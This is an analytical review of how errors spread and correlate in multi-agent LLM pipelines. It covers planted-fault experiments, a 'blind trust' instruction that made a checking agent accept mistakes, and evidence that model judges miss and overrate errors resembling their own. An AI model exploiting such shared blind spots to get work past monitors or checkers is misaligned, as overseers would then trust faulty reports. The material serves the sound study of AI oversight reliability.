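There is little reason to borrow the industrial values for AI agents. Rausand and Lundteigen list properties that make components vulnerable to the same cause, including shared design, software and procedures. Three agents running one model with one prompt share all of these. The checklists are also less precise than their percentages suggest. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions in the IEC 61508 version are ambiguous, that nobody explains the scores, and that improving one or two items does not change the result.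 For agents, researchers can instead measure how often models err together.

With larger panels, the model can be too pessimistic because it assumes that a shared cause misleads every assessor. If a confusing clause misleads only two of five, the other three still outvote them. The model can also understate the danger of shared errors, because it treats all wrong votes alike. When assessors vote on an amount rather than yes or no, two independent mistakes will rarely give the same wrong figure, so the votes disagree and a program can send the claim to a person. A shared misreading gives the same wrong figure three times, which looks like confirmation.

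### Errors that spread through a network

Chains and votes have a fixed end point, but in a workspace where agents read one another's messages and files, an error can keep spreading. Suppose four agents read each agent's output, and each reader has a 30% chance of accepting an error and passing it on. Each wrong statement then leads to an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new ones. Because this average is above one, the number of agents newly repeating the error tends to grow each round, reaching an average of about six in the tenth.

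A check that halves the chance of acceptance lowers the number to 0.6, and the error then dies out after an average of 1.5 further copies. In this model a check does not have to be very good, since any check that pushes acceptance below 25% stops the growth.

Whether a particular error spreads depends heavily on chance. At an average of 1.2, there is a 24% chance that all four readers reject the original error, and about 60% of errors eventually die out without any control. An organisation could watch several errors die out and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that its agents do not spread them.

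The simple model assumes that every reader is new, that readers decide independently, and that an agent repeats an error for one round and then drops it. A company's agents break all three assumptions. The same few agents read one another repeatedly, so an error can't spread beyond that group but has many chances to reach each agent in it. An agent that sees the same falsehood in three places may be more likely to believe it. The falsehood also tends to stay in the agent's notes, so the agent can repeat it in later rounds.

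*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models repeated contact between agents and errors that persist. In each round, an agent has probability a of adopting a falsehood from each misled agent it reads. An agent that already holds the falsehood drops it with probability δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside verification. The falsehood initially spreads to more agents if a × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back on one another. If every agent reads four others, ρ is four. If agents also drop every error after one round, δ is one, and the condition becomes the simple rule above.

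When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs of real agents, the values of δ were very low. For agents that all talk to one another, a was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. For a layered pipeline, a was 0.92 and δ was 0.005, and for agents around a central hub, a was 0.67 and δ was zero. The fitted δ summarises the whole curve, so it is not a count of actual corrections. Taken at face value, a δ of 0.025 means that an agent keeps a falsehood for 40 rounds on average.

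A check that halves acceptance from 0.37 to 0.185 still leaves it far above 0.025, so the falsehood spreads, but more slowly. Where agents hold on to errors, a control has to remove the copies they already have as well as block new ones. This gives some theoretical support to rolling back to a clean state, one of the six controls Reid and colleagues recommend.

The growth condition is of little use for a strictly one-way pipeline such as the four-agent claims desk. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and errors cannot multiply. The swapped policy number still passes from intake to payment, though, and one pass is enough to send the money to a stranger.

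### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In the models, the quality of a check is a number that a designer can choose. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that designers of some systems have much less control. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow developed what became normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Perrow held that in systems with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into a large accident before anyone understands what is happening. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they result from the design, though they may be rare.

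A claims desk can be both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Payment may go out seconds after the assessment, and agents may affect one another through a shared customer record that nobody thought of as a channel. On Perrow's view, added safeguards can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. A second checking agent, for example, would add another part that can fail and more connections for people to understand.

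Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied with studies of organisations that had dangerous work and good safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Their high-reliability theory attributes those records to how the organisations behave. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions, which include leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to a problem, continuous training, learning from near misses, and redundancy in the form of several independent channels for communication and decisions. The theory therefore predicts that extra safeguards help, provided the organisation is alert and well trained. *The Structural Compliance Thesis* also relies on organisation, but it puts more weight on formal authority than high-reliability researchers do, who tend to see bureaucratic rules as an obstacle to expert judgement.

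### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. In the book's conclusion, quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not to incompetence, and writes that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. His view is close to Perrow's but less fatalistic.

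Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences. The history therefore does not settle the argument, and a company with a log full of errors that its agents almost acted on faces the same ambiguity.

Sagan's later article on guards at nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, is more specific about how safeguards backfire. An added guard can introduce a shared error, one that disables the whole system, for example by being the insider who lets the thief in. Guards may do less because they count on each other. Managers may also take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms.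 Shared errors made the system backfire and shirking wasted effort, but overconfidence did not make it backfire.

Shirking can make two reviewers less reliable than one. A human reviewer who catches 80% of bad payments lets 20% past. Two such reviewers, working independently and just as hard, would let only 4% past. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only half, together they let 25% past. Adding the second reviewer makes things worse if each reviewer's catch rate falls below about 55%. *Redundancy and Reliability* contains a formal proof that such free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

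In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agrees that guards, unlike spare parts, can affect one another's performance, and extends the point to anyone with a safety-critical job. The same point applies to human oversight of agents. A reviewer who knows that three agents have already approved a claim may read it less carefully than one who sees it first, and d would then fall as the company adds earlier checks.

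### Leveson's criticism of both theories

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both theories misdescribe the systems they discuss. Perrow sorted industries by complexity and coupling, but his categories do not match their accident records. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing is in a low-risk category that includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that the classification might be circular, since a low accident rate could have made an industry seem simple. Leveson and colleagues add that coupling is usually a choice, because engineers can design a loosely coupled version of many systems, though it may be less efficient.

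High-reliability theory has the opposite flaw, they argue, because its successful examples were already loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. High-reliability researchers also picked organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common, which cannot show that the common practices caused the records. Those organisations also had stable equipment and nearly complete technical knowledge of it, which a company lacks if its model provider releases a new version every few months.

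Their deepest objection is that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief, normal signal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The lander crashed even though every part had met its specification. The claims desk fails in a similar way when the assessment agent calculates correctly from someone else's policy, so making that agent more accurate would not help.

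On this view, the effect of a safeguard depends on its type. Leveson and colleagues accept that a duplicate component helps against random breakdowns in a loosely coupled system, but not against a design error that the duplicate shares. Redundancy can also encourage risk-taking. Each joint on the space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring as a backup, and confidence in it contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. The first ring then failed, which led the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer removing the hazard, loosening the coupling, or adding an interlock that makes a dangerous state impossible. At the claims desk, the name check becomes an interlock if ordinary code blocks every payment without a match. It works whether the mismatch came from swapped digits, a corrupted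 record or an attacker.

However, someone has to think of each interlock first, and no one can write one for every clause in every policy. Evidence for Leveson's own method is also limited. Leveson and colleagues cite applications to spacecraft, missile defence and outpatient surgery, which show that analysts can use it on real systems, but present no comparison showing that organisations which used it had fewer accidents.

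Leveson and colleagues are more persuasive on who should have the power to stop a system. High-reliability researchers admire the rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that sailors can only decide to abort, and that aborting is almost always safe because the sky around a carrier is nearly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off. Whether local stop buttons suit an agent system therefore depends on whether stopping is safe. Holding one payment for an hour is usually safe, but halting the agent that books emergency plumbers during a flood may not be.

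Fault injection could partly test these views against each other. An insurer could run the desk with and without a second checking agent that uses the same model, on three sets of claims: one with random slips planted, one with clauses the model is known to misread, and one with nothing wrong. Leveson's account predicts that the second checker will help with the slips but do little for the misread clauses. High-reliability theory predicts an improvement on both, but only if the checkers are truly independent and the staff respond well to what they flag. If Perrow is right, adding the checker should also cause some new failures on the sound claims, through unplanned interactions.

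## Experiments on errors passing between agents

Several research groups have measured how errors pass between real agents, but they used exam-style questions and simulated office work rather than actual work such as claims handling. The most quoted figures come from Kim and colleagues, who gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams and compared the results, without deliberately introducing errors.

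### What the factor of 17 measures

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four team arrangements: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work.

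Independent agents reportedly amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by 4.4. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks and no team can fail more than 100%.

The confusion arises because Kim and colleagues define two ratios. The task-level ratio divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower values, calculated in the third column below.

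| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is a ratio that estimates, from the logs of each run, how much extra computational work resulted from coordination failures between agents. Even on that definition the number is odd, because independent agents have the highest factor although they send one another no messages and Kim and colleagues record a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. The figure also cannot be a multiple of total work, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It is safest to treat it as a rough index for ranking arrangements.

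The index did little to explain which teams succeeded. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 19 predictors to all 260 configurations. Neither amplification on its own (p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant) nor its interaction with the number of tools was significant. Its interaction with single-agent success was significant (p = 0.02), but not after correction for testing many predictors at once. The test was weak because the regression used only five amplification values, one for each arrangement, whatever the task or model. The null result therefore doesn't show that errors fail to spread.

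Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all teams and tasks, but the effect varied widely by type of task. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft crafting, independent teams solved 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0% that nearly doubled the failure rate.

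Judging by the logs, the results probably differed because some tasks were easier to divide than others. For the financial questions, one agent could research regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed operations. Crafting an object took a single agent three short steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and their messages used up a fixed budget. This was wasted effort rather than a spreading mistake, but comparing success rates cannot distinguish the two. Teams can also fail without either problem. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), Meiklejohn summarises 1,620 experiments called Silo-Bench, in which agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into a correct answer.

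Kim and colleagues' independent teams also did not vote, unlike the panels that reliability theory describes. A program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. The low success rate of independent teams is therefore not evidence against voting.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that teams catch errors. Teams in which an orchestrator or peers checked the work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. But the teams with checking solved about as many tasks as a single agent, perhaps because checking used budget that the agents needed for the tasks.

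### A wrong number becomes harder to find

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a pipeline that answered 140 questions about company finances, so that they would know where each mistake started and could follow it. They call these numbers hallucinations, the usual term for a model's plausible but false or unsupported statements.

The pipeline had four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Once the researcher had finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

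In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, which the writer blames on disrupted supply chains. The reviewer has no filing to consult and approves the report, which is entirely consistent. A checker could not find the false percentage or the false explanation in any source.

Their first experiment measured how well two detectors found the planted numbers at each stage. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without source documents, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with the known answers fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final reports, neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors.

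Singh and Pawar count those 82 as errors that survived undetected. But a detector also finds nothing when the writer has left the figure out, and their first experiment does not separate undetected errors from omitted ones. A later experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, shows how much this could matter. With no checks, more than a third of the planted errors disappeared from the text. The share remaining fell from 96.8% after the researcher to 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end.

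In the same experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a gate at each of the three handoffs, a program that compared the numbers with reference values and told the next agent to use the corrected figure. From the gates' results they calculate the study's best-known figures, that 24.6% of errors escape at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They conclude that once a false number is part of a narrative, it is almost impossible to recover.

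The 89.3% figure overstates the difficulty. The published confidence intervals imply that Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 planted errors at every gate, including errors no longer in the text. Dividing by only the remaining errors gives a less steep decline, assuming every error a gate flagged was still in the text.

| Position of the gate | Planted errors still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
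|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

On this reading, the last gate misses 57% of the remaining errors and catches the other 43%. Errors are still harder to detect once the writer has turned figures into prose.

The second and third gates added little, a less prominent result in the paper but a more worrying one for anyone who plans to add checks. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the other two caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that got past the first. Most of their flags were for errors that the first gate had already flagged and the next agent had failed to correct. If the gates had missed errors independently at the published rates, 10.6% would have escaped all three, but 23.1% did. Theory predicts this when repeated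 checks share a blind spot, although some of the missed errors may simply have changed form.

With the gates, only 16.2% of planted errors reached the final text, and the share of reports free of them rose from 18.6% to 68.6%. But the gates also lowered the reports' score for internal consistency, from 4.16 to 3.93 out of 5. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report.

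Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the same program run only at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place. But their final check could flag a bad report but not send it back for correction. A company that held failed reports for repair would presumably do better, so the comparison shows the value of acting on a check at least as much as the value of checking early.

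### Errors that fade along the chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It describes 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten general topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer. The errors in the 1,250 answers were the models' own.

The researchers split each answer into single claims and compared each claim with a set of reference facts. A language model also judged the claims, and a formula combined both assessments into a score from 0 (fully supported) to 1. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains.

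Although the answers contained fewer hallucinations, their factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains, partly because agents cut material. When Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims from one answer to the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, but also 11.4% as deleted and 3.8% as overcorrected, meaning that an agent spoiled or dropped something true. Only 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. The scoring also favours answers that stick to the textbook over those with unusual but correct detail, because any claim without a close match in the reference facts gets the worst possible score, even if it is true.

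The main chains appear to have run in one fixed order, from GPT-5.3 to DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3. The average score for GPT-5.3 matches the average for the first position in the chain to six decimal places, and the average for Llama 3 matches the average for the last position in three-agent chains. If the order was fixed, some of the headline improvement could come from switching to a model that scores better on this measure, rather than from one agent correcting another.

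A smaller test in the same paper allows a rough check on this improvement. Jamshidi and colleagues ran the three models in all six possible orders, and the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama 3 last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.33 when it came last, well below the 0.42 it scored when it came first. So roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 improvement remains when the same model is compared in first and last place. Errors probably did fade along these chains, but by less than the headline figure. Jamshidi and colleagues also announce runs with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results for them.

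### Why the two results differ

The two studies appear to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Singh and Pawar's well-known figures describe how hard errors are to detect, while Jamshidi and colleagues measure how much error remains. Singh and Pawar also counted the remaining errors, and that count fell to 63% of its starting level over four agents. In Jamshidi and colleagues' three-agent cascades, the final score was 64% of the first. The near match is a coincidence, given how different the tasks were, but both experiments found fewer errors at the end of the chain than at the start. The findings are compatible because many errors drop out along the chain while those that remain become harder to recognise.

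The task and the source of the errors affect whether an agent can correct a mistake. A model that has read widely about photosynthesis can correct a false statement about chloroplasts from memory, but it can't use general knowledge to work out that Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion rather than $71.2 billion, because both figures are believable. Singh and Pawar's results fit this explanation. Four models acting as sceptical reviewers at the first stage caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, many of which looked absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts.

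The information available to each agent probably matters too. In the cascades, every agent had the question and all the earlier answers, whereas Singh and Pawar's agents had only the last message. Neither research team varied these conditions one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributes. Rerunning the financial pipeline with the filings attached at every stage would help to show how much access to information matters.

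At the claims desk, a later agent may well correct a false statement about consumer law, which resembles the false statement about chloroplasts. It is less likely to correct a swapped policy number, which resembles the error in Boeing's costs.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

Tracing planted errors takes a lot of work, because every new arrangement of agents needs its own runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a method meant to predict the result for a whole system from measurements of the individual agents.

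The researchers run each question twice, once unchanged and once with an error added. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the content of each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. To predict how a whole workflow will respond, they multiply these estimates along each route and add the results.

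Suppose an error changes an agent's input by 0.5, the agent passes on 0.8 of any change, and the next agent passes on 0.5. The predicted change in the final answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the last agent also reads the faulty input directly, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.45. The full method tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance. Each agent therefore has a matrix instead of a single number, and the change in its output is this matrix times the change in its input. A factual error in the input can then show up partly as irrelevance in the output. A second matrix describes how several incoming messages combine into one input.

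Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several documents. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to the error, and compared that ranking with the one the method predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. A direct regression, which ignores the agents and predicts the final change from the planted error alone, reached 0.47.

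The method did much less well at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. An engineer could use such predictions to decide which of two designs is more sensitive to errors, but not to estimate how many wrong payments either would make. Yu and colleagues point out that their scores are not probabilities of failure.

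These results all depend on an AI judge's scores. Yu and colleagues compared their chosen judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the average scores of two other models. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. They say this comparison does not validate the older scores used for the main predictions.

They also compared errors from a common cause with errors that could cascade from one agent. When they put an error into text that every agent received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they gave the error to one agent, so most of those errors did not change the final answer. The difference is plausible because an error in the shared text may leave no agent with the correct version. The result suggests that a company should worry more about errors in a shared source, such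 as its price list, than about a mistake by one agent, at least when the other agents still have correct information.

The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the shared text was wrong. The loss also depended on how the workflow was arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all agents communicated with one another, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop.

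Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent's function and tried using the method to identify which agent had caused the drop in quality. Picking the agent whose output had deteriorated most was right only 43% of the time, because agents further along also produce poor work when their input is poor. Subtracting the deterioration due to each agent's input raised this to 77%.

### When a checker has orders to trust

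Bad instructions can do more harm than bad facts. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three existing multi-agent systems and ran each system once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in fixed stages, like a small development company. In Camel, two agents cooperate on online shopping tasks. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends doubtful answers back for correction.

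The experimenters first ran each system without faults, then measured robustness as the percentage of its solved tasks that it still solved with a fault. One fault, which they call blind trust, tells an agent to accept another agent's work without verifying it. They gave this instruction to the judge in Table-Critic and planted mistakes in the reasoning it was supposed to check. With GPT-5, the system still solved about 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved without the fault, a robustness score of 6.32%. With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved about 221 of 313, a score of 70.61%.

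Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to obedience. In the logs, GPT-5's judge generally followed the order and accepted the mistakes, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored it and challenged them. The explanation is plausible, but with only two models and one run per task, other differences could also explain the result.

Meiklejohn repeats the two percentages as a general comparison of the models, without mentioning that they come from Table-Critic alone. In MetaGPT and Camel, both models scored 0% under the same fault, so the less obedient model had no advantage there. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on some other faults. For example, when Jia and colleagues planted false facts in MetaGPT without ordering any agent to believe them, GPT-5 still solved 45.34% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, and DeepSeek-V3 still solved 23.29%. A stronger model seems better at noticing errors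 when it is free to look for them, and possibly worse when it is instructed not to.

A company could easily create this fault by accident. If the checking agent's prompt says that the intake agent has already confirmed the customer's identity, a model that follows its prompt has no reason to compare the names. That statement might be true when someone writes it and become false when another team changes the intake agent.

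How well the systems held up depended heavily on the type of fault. Ordinary rules in MetaGPT's code filtered out duplicated and misdirected messages, and it kept more than 93% of its solved tasks under those faults. When the user's instructions were vague or contradictory, none of the three systems kept more than about 41%. When Jia and colleagues corrupted a plan, Table-Critic kept over 89% of its tasks, while MetaGPT kept as little as 43.84%. They credit Table-Critic's loop of criticism and correction. That may be right, but MetaGPT was writing code while Table-Critic was reading tables, so the difference in tasks could also explain the gap.

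The single runs also make the scores less reliable, because a system will fail some tasks on a second attempt that it solved on the first, even without planted faults. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks when no faults were planted. Repeating the fault-free runs would have shown how much of each loss was ordinary variation.

Some evidence suggests that language models are sturdier than these results imply. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks in which some members could send arbitrary false messages, known as Byzantine faults. Networks of language-model agents were more reliable than networks of traditional software agents in a range of layouts. However, this comparison does not show whether a team of language models is safer than a single model.

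### From planted errors to deployed systems

Researchers plant faults because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes, many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce in a live system. A planted fault shows what happens after an error occurs, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often errors occur. If 61% of wrong figures reach the final report, a researcher agent that gets one figure in 100 wrong will put about six wrong figures into reports for every 1,000 it extracts. An agent that gets one in 10,000 wrong will put in about six for every 100,000, even though the pipeline is no better at stopping errors.

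The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Singh and Pawar changed numbers at random, and changed dollar amounts by at least 15%. A model that reads the wrong column of a table might give last year's figure, which could be off by only 3% and look reasonable. Singh and Pawar expect their gates to catch fewer of these small errors, because the gates ignore differences of up to 2%. On the other hand, models may make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that are easiest to plant, in which case the experiments would exaggerate the danger.

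These experiments use short tasks and end when the team gives its answer, so they don't measure what happens to an error afterwards. In longer-running work, an error left in a customer's record could mislead other agents. There are also more chances to notice the error, because the affected customer may call to report it.

The models also keep changing. Singh and Pawar used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic withdrew one of the models Kim and colleagues were testing before they had finished. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so even the GPT-5.3 used in the cascade study soon had a successor. Newer models will probably make fewer errors, but how they will handle the errors they receive is harder to predict. GPT-5's mixed results against an older rival model show that this can depend on the wording of a prompt.

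Limits that come from missing information should remain even as models change. Even a capable reviewer that never sees the filing cannot restore Boeing's true cost figures unless it already knows them or can look them up. A company can check its own system for such gaps by listing what each agent can see, without running any experiments.

To measure its actual rates, a company would have to plant errors in a copy of its own pipeline. If about 60% of them got through, it would need around 370 planted errors, close to the number Singh and Pawar used, to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed a model. The approach of Yu and colleagues could reduce this repeat testing. Their estimates of an agent's response became fairly stable after about 100 measurements, so in principle the company could re-measure only the agent whose model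 had changed and recalculate the rest. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the predictions remain accurate after such a change.

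## Measurements of shared errors and wrong agreement among models

A checking agent can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. The three-voter calculation assumed, for illustration, that half of each assessor's errors had a shared cause. Researchers have measured how often real models err together, mostly on exam questions, and how often a model abandons a right answer after seeing what others said.

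### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models and three datasets: 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 14,042 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random.

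Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. Part of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share, and switching to a new model would do little to reduce that part.

Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both get wrong, rising to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

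Different brand names also don't guarantee that models make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The multiple-choice format can itself create some shared structure in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the option's letter rather than its content. But that pattern depended on one very small model, so the result supports rotating the options more than it supports dismissing the larger survey.

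### CAPA, a measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

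CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real models and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the real models agree no more than expected, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. They choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10, so they agree on 76 questions in total. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

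If the two models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, gives 0.375 in both cases because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one that splits it 49 to 51.

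If the second model in this example checks the first, it agrees with 6 of the first model's 20 errors, so it misses 30% of them. An independent checker of the same accuracy would miss about 7%. With a CAPA of 0.31, more than four times as many errors can therefore get past the check as with an independent checker.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, and the researchers did not establish what does. More accurate models make fewer errors, so a higher CAPA need not mean more joint failures. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions could make all the same mistakes and still give the same wrong answer less often than the pair above.

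### Judges that resemble what they judge

Companies often use one model to grade another, and similarity between the two biases the grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The more a model's errors resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

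For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% against 51%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge's own answers as the answer key and found a similar distortion. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. At the claims desk, a checking agent that resembles the assessment agent could miss that agent's errors and report that it is performing well. The insurer would need a sample of claims with independently verified outcomes to notice the problem.

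When model judges tend to make the same errors, a panel provides fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for correlated votes then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Any mistakes in the reference answers would inflate that count, because judges who all answered correctly would be marked wrong.

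Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

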